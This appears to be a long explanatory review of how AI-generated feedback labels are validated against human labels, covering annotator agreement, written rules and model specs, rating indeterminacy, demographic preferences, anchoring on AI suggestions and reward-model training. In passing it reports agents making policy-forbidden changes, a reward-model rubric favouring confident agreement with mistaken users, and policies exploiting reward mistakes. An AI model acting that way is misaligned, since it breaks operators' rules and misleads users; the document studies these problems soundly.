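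But specific rules leave gaps. When people tried to provoke any kind of harm, at least 19 of 566 conversations contained a harm that no specific rule covered. Rules about single responses can also miss a bias that appears only across many of them. Sparrow had a rule against stereotypes, and training made it better at following its rules in general. Yet its average bias score on ambiguous questions about social groups rose from 0.05 to 0.10, on a scale from 0 (no lean toward stereotypes) to 1 (always the stereotyped answer). Glaese and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that never says women make bad scientists but rarely mentions women when asked about notable scientists. A labeler could judge each answer correctly under the rule and still miss the bias.

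### Two people reading one policy

A written policy can serve as an answer key only if careful readers mostly agree on what it requires. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested this with AI agents that handled customer requests for a simulated airline and online shop. Each business had a written policy on which changes an agent could make. In one case, a customer asked to cancel a reservation, and the agent politely did so even though the policy didn't allow it.

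Two people independently labeled 120 of these episodes. They agreed on whether the agent had followed the policy in only 65 percent of them. They then met and narrowed the question to whether the final result was allowed, regardless of any missteps the agent had corrected along the way. When they judged the episodes again, agreement rose to 74.2 percent, but kappa was only 0.306. Both now called more episodes compliant, which raised the agreement expected by chance to about 63 percent.

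The two annotators were Im and a colleague. The sample deliberately included episodes on which automatic evaluators disagreed, so annotators might agree more often on ordinary cases. But these two were working from a document, had discussed how to read it, and were judging fairly concrete actions, all of which probably made agreement easier.

People agree much more on narrower questions. For *CompOrca* (2026), two annotators decided whether a response did what the user had asked or not. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of annotators checked each response for one specified violation. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) is closer to Im's study, since its annotators looked for any policy violation in an agent's work:

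| Source and question | Items | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CompOrca*: did the response comply with the request? | 150 | 96.7% | 0.93 |
| *EUDAIMONIA*: did it commit this violation? | 90 | 88.9% | 0.76 |
| Im: did the agent handle the request correctly? | 120 | 84.2% | 0.69 |
| *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*: did the agent violate a policy? | 30 | 90.0% | 0.52 |
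| Im: did the agent follow the policy? | 120 | 74.2% | 0.31 |

These studies used different material, so the table can't show how much of the difference comes from the wording of the question. But the results are consistent with the experience of Mu and colleagues and of Glaese and colleagues, who both got more reliable labels by splitting broad judgements into specific ones.

AI labelers may follow written rules better than people do. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) reports that language models followed a detailed specification more faithfully than human annotators, who often used intuition instead. Detailed definitions and panels of models also cut disagreement between models by a factor of up to 57. This consistency is useful, but models can also agree because they share a misreading.

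Other results are less encouraging. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, a committee of three recent models agreed with the human verdict on 24 of 30 runs, but the kappa was 0.14. The committee caught only one of the five violations people had found, and it must also have flagged two runs that people considered acceptable.

In Im's study, giving a judge the written policy sometimes made it worse. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, became stricter but no better at telling good episodes from bad ones. Without the policy, it passed six of 11 episodes in which an agent had made a forbidden change, and failed 11 of the 55 episodes that people considered correct in every respect. With the policy, it caught all 11 forbidden changes but failed 40 of the 55 correct episodes.

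### When the rules conflict

Some disagreements come from the rules themselves. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for such cases in OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how the company's models should behave. They generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two reasonable values. In one, a user asked for a paragraph, without caveats, promising the board that moving to cloud computing would definitely halve costs.

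The researchers gave three models the full Model Spec and asked them to grade 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models. Claude 4 Sonnet found problems in 48.1 percent of the responses, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 36.5 percent and o3 in 35.5 percent. Pairs of graders agreed on 67.5 to 76.8 percent of the responses, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more raters, was 0.42.

Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and concluded that most came from different readings of the Spec, not from carelessness. For example, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. One grader passed the response because everything in it was true, while another failed it because leaving out two well-established theories made it inaccurate. The Spec calls for factual accuracy but didn't settle whether a deliberate omission breaks that rule.

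The researchers designed these requests to cause conflict, so a kappa of 0.42 probably understates agreement on everyday requests. But difficult requests are where a developer most needs a standard that doesn't depend on the labeler.

In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) measured how often principles conflict in ordinary preference data. They had GPT-4o decide which response in each pair better fit each of 21 principles. In 15 to 20 percent of pairs, at least two principles favored different responses. In many of the remaining pairs, no principle favored either response. In both cases, the labeler had to use its own judgement.

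In the remaining pairs, every principle that distinguished between the two responses supported the same one. The human label favored the other response in 28.9 percent of these pairs in Anthropic's harmlessness data and 14.4 percent in PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset. These disagreements are weaker evidence of annotator error than they may seem, because the annotators hadn't been working from these 21 principles and the verdicts on what the principles required came from GPT-4o.

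When Buyl and colleagues asked AI models which response was better overall, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went against the consensus in Anthropic's data 9.3 percent of the time, DeepSeek-V3 15.6 percent, and GPT-4o only 0.65 percent. They explain that GPT-4o was agreeing with its own reading of the principles. If Claude had interpreted the principles instead, it would presumably have had the lowest rate. The test is still circular, but the reference is now a model's interpretation instead of an annotator's preference. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) concludes from the same study that the principles people write down can differ significantly from those that labelers enforce.

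### How preferences return through the rules

Even clear rules often allow more than one acceptable response. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defense. OpenAI's models all refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The graders marked every response as compliant. A developer who wants to favor the more helpful refusals needs another rule or another source of preferences.

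Rule-based rewards get those preferences from R, the ordinary reward model in the formula. If R gives long answers higher scores and no proposition covers length, the trained model will learn to write long answers whenever they satisfy the rules.

Preferences can also shape the rules directly. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, by Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), describes ARGO, a method for turning a reward model into a written rubric. A language model proposes rubrics, and an LLM judge uses each one to compare pairs of responses. Reinforcement learning then favors the rubrics that bring the judge's preferences closest to the reward model's.

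One of the reward models was trained on the choices of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users. Its rubric included practical criteria such as relevance and clear structure, but also a statement that concrete output was "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies" were present. The model also appeared to give higher scores to responses that accepted the user's premise and confirmed the user's view in a confident tone. A second reward model was trained on the choices of people who knew OpenAI's policies well, and its rubric put more emphasis on accuracy and on not inventing details. The two groups had seen different prompts and responses, so their preferences explain only part of the difference between the rubrics.

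The first rubric includes, as instructions, several of the biases found in experiments on human labels. An AI labeler that followed it perfectly would reward confident agreement with users who were wrong. Sodhi and colleagues developed ARGO to expose such biases so that developers can correct them, not to recommend the rubrics for training. Written rules help here because a sentence that excuses inaccuracies is much easier to notice than a pattern in thousands of labels. The researchers say it is still unclear whether deleting such a sentence would reliably remove the behavior from a model trained with the edited rubric.

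Their results also show why high agreement is a poor reason to trust a rubric. Rubrics optimized to match the reward model reached about 76 percent accuracy, compared with about 64 percent for those optimized to match users' original choices. Sodhi and colleagues think the reward model smooths out noise in those choices. But its judgments can still contain any bias the users share.

### Asking the public about the rules

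A developer can also use human preferences to check the rules instead of the labels. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each read between five and 20 prompts, mostly on subjects where the ideal answer is debatable, and ranked four possible responses to each prompt. A reasoning model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time. Disagreements were most common on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

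The study suggests that the Spec is broadly acceptable to these participants, at least as one model applies it. But the ranking model had been trained on data related to human preferences, and OpenAI says this probably influenced its interpretation. Some of the 80 percent agreement may therefore come from what the model had already learned about people's preferences. Researchers could test this by having the same model rank the responses without the Spec, and again with some of its principles reversed. If agreement stayed near 80 percent, the Spec would have contributed little to it.

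OpenAI also used the results to propose changes to the Spec. In one version of the process, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested edits and kept those that brought the rankings closer to the participants'. This makes sense for questions of value, such as how freely a model should discuss politics, but for questions of fact it could write a popular mistake into the rules. Staff reviewed the proposals and rejected some, partly because participants had judged single conversations and hadn't considered wider risks such as large-scale political manipulation. OpenAI acknowledges that an unbiased or objective reading of the Spec "isn't feasible" because the document leaves so much open to interpretation.

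### Moving the judgement to the authors

Supporters of written rules argue that human labeling depends on them too. Lilian Weng, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, told VentureBeat that asking annotators which response is safer produces poor data because people understand safety differently. Developers make the instructions narrower, she said, until "you're left with the same rules we give to a model". Mu and colleagues' annotators, for example, had detailed scoring guidelines.

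If Weng is right, replacing annotators with an AI labeler removes a step where the rules can get lost, and the remaining choices are easier to inspect. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as a public reference point that people can criticize and help improve. Rules are also easier to correct than labels. When Mu and colleagues improved a grader's prompt, the change applied to every response at once, whereas a mistake in the instructions to annotators could require collecting the data again.

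The argument is strongest for criteria people can state precisely, such as whether a refusal contains an apology. Mu and colleagues say their method would be harder to apply to the quality of an essay. The disagreement over Im's airline policy suggests that even with a detailed document, annotators and models may not apply the same rules in practice.

The opposing view is that written rules move the bias from annotators to the people who write the rules. A few researchers writing rules can influence a model more than thousands of annotators, whose individual quirks partly cancel out. Bai and colleagues say they chose their principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way for research and that a wider group should rewrite them. Publishing the rules lets people criticise them but doesn't give critics the power to change them. Mu and colleagues add that shifting safety judgements from people to a language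 model reduces human supervision and could magnify the model's own biases.

The annotators preferred responses that gave a US suicide hotline number. Under Mu and colleagues' example policy, a soft refusal has to encourage the user to seek professional help, but it ranks higher if it provides no specific resources, so they mark down a sample response that includes a US hotline. This rule removes the annotators' bias toward American users, but it also withholds the number from Americans who could use it. Anyone who reads the policy can see this problem and propose a better rule, such as giving a number that works in the user's country. But measuring how faithfully an AI labeler follows the rule can't show whether people in distress are better off without a number to call.

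## Which people supply the labels, and how far they agree

Developers who don't want a few rule-writers to settle every question can keep human labels as the standard but collect them more carefully. They can let annotators accept more than one label, recruit people who know the subject, score groups separately when they disagree, and hide the AI labeler's answer until annotators have given their own. These changes can fix several faults in the human labels, but not a mistake that all the annotators share.

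### When more than one label is acceptable

Annotators usually have to choose one label per item, even if they think two are reasonable. The comment "you people never learn" could be an attack on an ethnic group or a joke about a rival football team, so an annotator could defend labeling it either toxic or not toxic. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. It differs from ordinary disagreement because a single person may accept both labels. It can come from missing context or a vague definition of a word like "toxic".

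If an annotator must pick one label and picks "not toxic", researchers can't tell whether that person ruled out "toxic" or only leaned against it. Guerdan and colleagues prove that researchers can't determine from forced choices which labels people find acceptable unless the instructions specify what to choose when several labels fit.

Their alternative is to ask for every label that could reasonably apply, which they call a response set. For each item, researchers calculate the share of people, H, who included each label. If half of them include "toxic" and 80 percent include "not toxic", the reference is 0.5 and 0.8, which don't have to add up to 1. The LLM judge answers the same question several times, which gives its own shares, J. Its error on the item is:

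error = Σₖ (Jₖ − Hₖ)²

Here k runs over the possible labels, and the judge's score is the average over all items. A judge with shares of 0.7 and 0.8 would have an error of 0.04 on this item.

How researchers ask the question can change which judge looks better. Suppose a panel is labeling 100 comments as "toxic" or "not toxic". It finds 80 of them clear and considers both labels reasonable for the other 20, but calls those 20 "not toxic" when forced to choose. Judge A also accepts both labels for the 20 but calls them "toxic" when forced to choose, and it mislabels four of the clear comments. Judge B accepts only "not toxic" for the 20 and mislabels eight of the clear comments.

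| | Agreement on forced choices | Agreement on acceptable labels |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 76% | 96% |
| Judge B | 92% | 72% |

Judge B looks better on forced choices because it happens to settle the unclear cases the same way people do. But Judge A is the better choice for a website that aims to remove anything people could reasonably call toxic, because it would make the right decision on 96 comments, compared with 72 for Judge B.

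Guerdan and colleagues found a similar reversal on a real dataset of online comments. Mistral Small ranked first of eight judges by agreement with response sets but seventh by agreement with forced choices. On practical jobs such as deciding which outputs to block, judges selected by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31 percent worse than judges selected by response sets, across 11 rating tasks and nine models.

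However, the human response sets in these experiments were simulated. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers assumed that a share of the people who chose one label would also have accepted the other, and they varied that share. The best forced-choice measure, which compares the spread of people's labels instead of the majority label, did nearly as well until the share reached about 20 to 30 percent. Nobody knows the real share for these datasets, so the 31 percent figure shows only how bad the problem could be.

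A cheaper solution is to add a "maybe" or "tie" option and explain when to use it. Researchers who already have forced choices can collect both forced choices and response sets for a small sample. In the simulations, 100 such items worked almost as well as complete response sets.

In preference data, annotators who must choose between two equally good responses may record a preference they don't have. If they settle such ties by choosing the longer response, the labels will be biased toward length. A tie option would prevent this, but it wouldn't help with an annotator who sincerely prefers the padded response.

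### What a weak consensus can support

Pooling labels from several people gives a poor reference if those people barely agree. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 write legal analyses of freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three LLM judges rated the analyses of 22 cases. For each step in the argument, they compared the analysis with the court's reasoning and scored its completeness from 1 to 5.

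The LLM judges agreed with each other more than the students did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 compared with 0.09. The judges' scores correlated weakly with the students' average score, at 0.16 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.24 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.33 for GPT-5.5. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but not a valid substitute for human evaluation.

The students' alpha was low partly because they gave high scores to most of the analyses, which raised the agreement expected by chance. Still, 87 percent of their ratings were within one point of each other.

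But such a noisy reference also limits how well any judge can do. As a rough estimate, treat 0.09 as the reliability of one student's score. The standard formula for averaging raters then gives the average of three students a reliability of 0.23:

(3 × 0.09) / (1 + 2 × 0.09) = 0.23

Even a judge that perfectly measured the quality the students were trying to rate would be expected to correlate with their average score at only about 0.48 (the square root of 0.23). The real judges reached between a third and two-thirds of that, so some of their apparent weakness may be noise in the students' scores. By the same formula, it would take about 40 students to raise the reliability to 0.8.

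The students' ratings can support a broad conclusion. All three students and all three judges ranked the three prompting methods in the same order, with the expert-written instructions first. But the ratings are much too noisy to show which of two similar analyses is better, and probably too noisy to rank the three judges. They also can't explain why the judges agreed with each other, since the judges might have shared a bias or noticed something the students missed. The judges agreed little on how concise the analyses were, with an alpha of 0.08, slightly below the students' 0.11.

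### Whose preferences the labels record

Some disagreement between annotators is noise, but some reflects real differences between groups. Two datasets made these differences easier to study. DICES (2023) contains safety ratings of chatbot conversations from a demographically varied pool of raters. PRISM (2024) contains preferences from a demographically balanced group and focuses on conversations about values.

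A newer and much larger study, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among four responses to each of 20 everyday prompts. One was a Llama model's ordinary response. The researchers had selected the other three to express different values, with one at each end of a scale and one in the middle. For most prompts, the scale ran either from traditional to secular values or from economic and physical security to self-expression.

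In every country, most people's choices averaged near the middle, but substantial numbers leaned toward each combination of values. The researchers also had 21 language models answer the same prompts. In English, the models' responses fell almost entirely on the secular and self-expression side, a region that contained only 41 percent of people's average positions.

The other 59 percent did not necessarily dislike the models' responses. The 41 percent figure covers two broad scales, and the main analysis leaves out every case in which someone chose the ordinary Llama response. An LLM judge also classified the models' responses, and it was 80 to 91 percent accurate on the examples the researchers had labeled.

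The narrow range of responses is a problem for preference data because annotators can choose only from the responses they see. On average across models, only 15 percent of ordinary sets of four responses included one with traditional values, and 30 percent included one that emphasized security. If a diverse panel has to choose among four secular responses, its members will seem to agree more than they do, and an AI labeler may appear to match all of them. Asking a model for four responses that "represent diverse values" raised the shares to 60 percent for traditional values and 53 percent for security.

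Zhang, Milli and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of responses, so other researchers can see how people's choices differ instead of relying on one person's choice.

### Scoring against a distribution or against each group

If 60 percent of annotators prefer response A, the majority label is A. An AI labeler that chooses A gets full credit, just as it would if 99 percent preferred A. Researchers can instead compare the probability the labeler gives A with the share of annotators who prefer it. If they measure error as the squared difference, then in the 60 percent case a labeler that gives A a probability of 100 percent has an error of 0.16, and one that gives it 60 percent has no error.

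This rewards a labeler for recognizing that opinion is divided, but it doesn't show who is on each side. For that, researchers need a separate score for each group. Suppose one group supplies most of the labels:

| Annotators | Share of labels | Agreement with the AI labeler |
|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 90% | 85% |
| Smaller group | 10% | 45% |
| Everyone | 100% | 81% |

The overall rate looks respectable, although the labeler does worse than chance for the smaller group. A developer who chooses prompts by overall agreement has little reason to fix this, because improving agreement with the larger group by 5 points would raise the total as much as improving it by 45 points for the smaller one. In a real example, models passed Omar and colleagues' test overall but failed among Latinx annotators.

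A labeler can score low for a group without misrepresenting it, because the group's own members may disagree with each other. The fair comparison is therefore with a matched human baseline from the same group. Scores for small groups are also uncertain. With 100 labels, a 45 percent agreement rate has a margin of error of about 10 points.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

Whether an AI labeler should match the spread of human opinion depends on what people disagree about. If 60 percent of annotators wrongly prefer the egg recipe that produces a hard yolk, a labeler that matches their split assigns the wrong recipe a 60 percent probability. A more varied panel would help only if some of its members knew more about cooking eggs.

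Suppose a user tells a chatbot about a death in the family. In a similar example from Zhang, Milli and colleagues, some people want a response that draws on their faith and others want secular comfort. Neither group is mistaken. If the chatbot is meant to serve both, their preferences are part of the target, and an AI labeler that always chooses the secular response is less accurate, not less biased. On a question like this, agreement with users tests the labeler directly and isn't circular.

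The choice of annotators can introduce bias even when they report their own preferences perfectly. For example, the preferences of young Americans may not represent those of a chatbot's users in India.

Many preference labels mix facts and values. Someone who picks a longer answer may enjoy the detail or may wrongly assume that length means accuracy. In the suicide hotline case, whether the number works for the user is a question of fact. How a reply should balance comfort and referral is partly a question of values, but it also depends on what helps people in distress.

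Researchers can separate factual mistakes from differences in values by asking about accuracy and preference in different questions, as Wu and Aji did. They can also give annotators the missing information and see whether the disagreement shrinks. Annotators who stop recommending the US number once they learn where the user lives were mistaken about the facts. If two groups still disagree after checking the same information, they more likely differ in values.

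Even when a disagreement is about values, a developer doesn't have to copy every preference. If most members of one group thought it was acceptable for a chatbot to insult another group, scoring each group separately would reveal the conflict, but someone would still have to decide whose view should prevail. That policy decision raises the same questions about authority as writing the rules does.

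### Crowdworkers and trained annotators

When annotators make factual mistakes or apply a definition inconsistently, the obvious solution is to use people with more knowledge or training. *The Explanation Makes Sense* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026) compares two trained researchers with 124 crowdworkers in classifying short news excerpts as left, center or right. The reference label for each of the 60 excerpts came from AllSides, a website that rates the political leaning of news publishers.

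The two researchers matched the reference on 90 and 82 percent of the excerpts and agreed with each other on 91.7 percent. The crowdworkers matched the reference 47 percent of the time, and the average alpha among them was only 0.18.

Training seems to have removed much of the noise, but if the AllSides labels are right, some shared error remained. Both researchers chose "center" more often than it appears in the AllSides labels. This may not be a mistake, because those labels describe a publisher's general leaning, and a partisan outlet can publish a neutral paragraph. Wang and colleagues describe the labels as a convention, not the objective truth. The researchers were better at applying that convention, which doesn't necessarily mean they were less biased.

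The same study shows how much the choice of reference labels can affect an AI labeler's score. GPT-4o's labels matched the crowdworkers' unaided choices 61 percent of the time but matched the AllSides labels only 49 percent of the time.

Knowing a subject also doesn't protect people from every bias, as the effect of length on the lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study suggests. Experts are therefore a better reference mainly for mistakes that their knowledge helps them detect. For other biases, researchers need to test experts as carefully as they would test crowdworkers.

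### Labels made after seeing the AI's answer

People who review AI labels, perhaps to save the cost of labeling everything from scratch, tend to accept them. Their labels are then a poor test of the model that made the suggestions. Suppose an AI labeler agrees with unaided annotators on 60 percent of items. If annotators see its answers and adopt half of those they would otherwise have rejected, its agreement rate will rise to 80 percent even though the labeler is no better.

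In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured this effect in an experiment with 410 crowdworkers. In the main part, the crowdworkers read 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines, and marked which of 20 themes appeared in each. Five people labeled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. A control group worked alone, while other groups saw themes suggested by GPT-4:

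| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's themes that at least three people chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's themes that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 score | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The ranges cover three ways of presenting the suggestions, and the F1 score of 0.79 comes from the version that listed them as plain text. GPT-4's labels were the same throughout, so its score improved only because the human labels changed. The suggestions also changed the apparent findings about the community. The control group found four excerpts in which people based their vaccine decisions on data, while a group that saw the suggestions found 19.

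Some of the added labels may have been correct, because a suggestion can remind people of a theme they overlooked. Even then, the labels are no longer an independent check on GPT-4. The suggestions didn't save time. Crowdworkers spent an average of 54 seconds on an excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although the longer times include an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

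Wang and colleagues found a smaller effect in their news study. Each crowdworker classified three excerpts, then classified them again after seeing GPT-4o's labels and explanations. Agreement with GPT-4o rose from 61.3 to 71.8 percent. Crowdworkers switched to GPT-4o's label in 42 of the 144 cases where they had disagreed with it, and abandoned a label they had shared with it in only three cases.

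The crowdworkers also agreed with each other more, with their average alpha rising from 0.18 to 0.28. Their overall match with AllSides stayed at 47 percent, although researchers often take higher agreement as a sign of better labels. Their match rose from 68 to 76 percent when GPT-4o matched AllSides and fell from 26 to 18 percent when it didn't.

This study had no group that reread the excerpts without help, so some people might have changed their minds anyway. But that wouldn't easily explain why so many changes were toward GPT-4o's answers. The effect may be smaller because people had already committed to an answer, or because the task was different.

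Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested how well people catch mistakes in AI suggestions. They asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly found in company reports. The researchers, who knew the correct figures, had written the suggestions themselves and planted errors in them. Crowdworkers caught 82 percent of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31 percent of those that required them to understand the reporting rules. Everyone saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many of these errors people would have made on their own.

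Half of the crowdworkers had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected an AI suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions than the other half, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 percent compared with 66. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no clear difference. People who were skeptical of AI were more accurate than those who liked it, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong suggestions. The choice of reviewers can therefore affect labels even when the question is factual.

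A developer can still use AI suggestions to speed up the labeling of training data, but evaluating the AI labeler requires a separate set of items that people have labeled without seeing its answers.

### People write the criteria and the model looks for them

Labeling without any help avoids this influence but is slow, and people may apply their standards inconsistently. Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, proposes a way to divide the work. People decide what a good response should contain, and a language model only checks whether each response contains it:

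1. An expert reads several responses to a question in random order, without knowing which system wrote them, and highlights or notes the information that matters. Each piece of information is called a nugget.
2. The expert marks each nugget as something a response must have, should have or should avoid.
3. A language model rewrites the expert's note as a clear question, which the expert can edit.
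4. The model looks for the nugget in every response, grades how well each one covers it, and quotes the relevant passage.
5. The expert checks the results and can change the wording of a nugget or how much each category counts.

In Dietz's example, the responses are about the growing demand for avocados. An expert highlights a sentence about criminal groups in Mexico and notes that crime has increased. The model turns this into a question about how the demand has contributed to crime there, then searches the other responses for an answer.

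The expert forms a judgement before seeing any suggestion from the model, which makes it harder to approve one without thinking. The model's task is also narrow, and people can check its work by reading the quoted passage. This resembles the yes-or-no questions in rule-based rewards, except that an expert writes new criteria for each question instead of relying on one general policy.

Dietz describes a prototype and doesn't report any tests of whether it produces better evaluations. Bias could still enter at several points. Experts build their lists from existing responses, so they may overlook something important that every response left out. Counting the nuggets a response covers could favor long responses, unless the expert also lists padding as something to avoid. In the last step, experts compare the final ranking with their own impression of the systems. If they keep adjusting the nuggets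 until the two match, a preference for length or a confident tone could return.

Researchers could test the method by having two experts separately write nuggets for the same questions, then comparing the resulting rankings. They could also ask people who haven't seen the model's grades to look for the nuggets in a sample of responses, which would show how often the model misses one or finds one that isn't there.

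## Effects on the trained model and its users

Developers can check labels against answer keys, written rules or the judgments of carefully chosen annotators, or they can check what training on the labels produces. If AI feedback is less biased than human feedback, a model trained on it should, for example, rely less on stereotypes or lead fewer users into bad decisions. Win rates also measure a result of training, but they record what raters like when they first read a response. To avoid circularity, researchers have to measure something other than raters' preferences, such as the trained model's accuracy or whether its users end up better off.

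### Accurate labels and better policies

Developers usually check labels instead of training a model on them because checking takes far fewer resources. Checking is a good substitute only if more accurate labels lead to better models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested this with nine reward models. A small Llama model wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model's scores determined which response counted as chosen and which as rejected. The researchers then trained nine copies of the Llama model, one on each set of labels, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses without a separate reinforcement learning step. Over six days, visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes comparing the nine trained copies with each other and with three unmodified Llama models.

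The best policy scored 1216 and the worst 1172, which implies that the best would win about 56 percent of comparisons between the two. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the original model's 1178, so training appears not to have improved them.

The best predictor of a policy's score was how accurately its reward model had predicted earlier Chatbot Arena votes. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77, or 0.80 when they gave more weight to the types of prompt on which a reward model did worst. With only nine policies, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 0.77 correlation is about 0.2 to 0.95. They also compared dozens of combinations of measure and subject, and the best of many predictors tends to look better than it is.

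This result is still circular, because visitors to the same website supplied both the votes that defined accuracy and the final verdicts on the policies. A shared taste for padding would therefore raise both accuracy and the policies' results. Accuracy on problems with checkable answers predicted those results less well, with a correlation of about 0.6 when calculated from the published scores. The reward model InternLM2-20B was right on 63 percent of these problems and its smaller version on 60 percent, yet the policy trained with the smaller one scored 31 points higher.

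Malik and colleagues used outcomes that depend much less on human preference, mainly tests of math, coding, knowledge and following instructions. They first tried best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes several responses (here 16) and a reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models, the average score on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the average score of the responses the reward model picked.

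The link between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the results was much weaker when Malik and colleagues used the reward models for training. They trained the same starting policy with each of 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with low RewardBench 2 scores gave worse results, but those that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality, close to the 60.3 that the starting policy had reached through DPO. Some reward models with top scores hardly helped. These had been built from a different version of the underlying Llama model than the policy, or had learned from different prompts than those used in training. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training results.

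### Why an accurate reward model can train a policy slowly

A reward model's accuracy depends only on which response it scores higher, while reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. Suppose a policy is equally likely to write any of three responses. One reward model scores them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and another scores them 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51. Both rank the responses correctly, but the second produces only very small updates to the policy.

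Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this spread as reward variance, the average squared distance between a response's score and the policy's mean score. In the example, the variance is about 0.107 for the first reward model and 0.00007 for the second. They prove that the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount is at least proportional to:

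(reward variance)^(−1/3)

The second reward model has 1,600 times less variance, so this minimum time is about 12 times longer. Developers can't fix the problem by multiplying every score by 100, because they normally put reward models on a common scale first. The minimum time therefore depends on how widely scores vary among responses the policy is likely to write, compared with responses in general.

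For their main experiment, Razin and colleagues treated one existing reward model's preferences as the truth and trained others to imitate it. They also made a version of the true reward that kept every ranking but pushed the scores closer together. These are four of the seven rewards they tested on a small language model:

| Reward used in training | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Reward variance |
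|---|---|---|
| Imitation, trained on the policy's own responses | 66.0% | 0.630 |
| Imitation, trained on other models' responses | 58.7% | 0.314 |
| The true reward | 100% | 0.256 |
| The true reward with compressed scores | 100% | 0.111 |

The compressed reward never ranked two responses wrongly, but it improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. For the first few passes through the data, an imitation of the true reward could work better than the true reward itself. With longer training, policies trained on imitations stopped improving sooner and sometimes got worse, because they began to exploit the imitations' mistakes.

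After one pass through the data, the policy's true improvement correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful, because the researchers compared only a handful of rewards and deliberately included a perfectly accurate one that would train slowly. An average of variance and accuracy predicted improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94.

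These findings make it harder to compare human and AI feedback by the performance of the trained policies. If the policy trained on AI labels performs better, its labels may have been more accurate, or its reward model may have spread the scores more widely. A wider spread could also explain why one of the summarizers in the Google study did better with raters even though its reward model was less accurate. Razin and colleagues used a reward model as their "truth", so their experiments explain how training works but don't show whether anyone's labels were right.

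### Principles from the public and a test of stereotypes

Measuring bias directly in the trained model avoids some of these problems. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) compares two models trained identically with AI feedback except for the written principles. One used the principles Anthropic had published for Claude, and the other used principles from a sample of 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers excluded people who had never heard of generative AI.

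Participants proposed rules for a chatbot on Polis, an online discussion platform, and voted on each other's proposals. After the researchers removed duplicates and unusable statements, 275 remained. Software sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, and each statement received a score:

group-aware consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

If 95 percent of a large group and 50 percent of a small one want a rule, its score is 0.475, the product of the two shares, so it fails even though most participants support it. The cutoff was about 0.72, so every rule on the final list had estimated support from at least 72 percent of each group. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) still describes the process as a kind of majority rule, and people whose views are unpopular in both groups do lose out. About half of the ideas in the public's principles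 also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's list put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities.

The researchers kept everything else in training the same, including the prompts, the human data on helpfulness and the random seeds. They then tested both models on the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), where a model gets questions about people from different social groups without enough information to answer them. For example, it might read about two job applicants, one of whom uses a wheelchair, and have to identify which one was unqualified. The right answer is that there is no way to tell from the text, and a model that picks the wheelchair user is relying on a stereotype.

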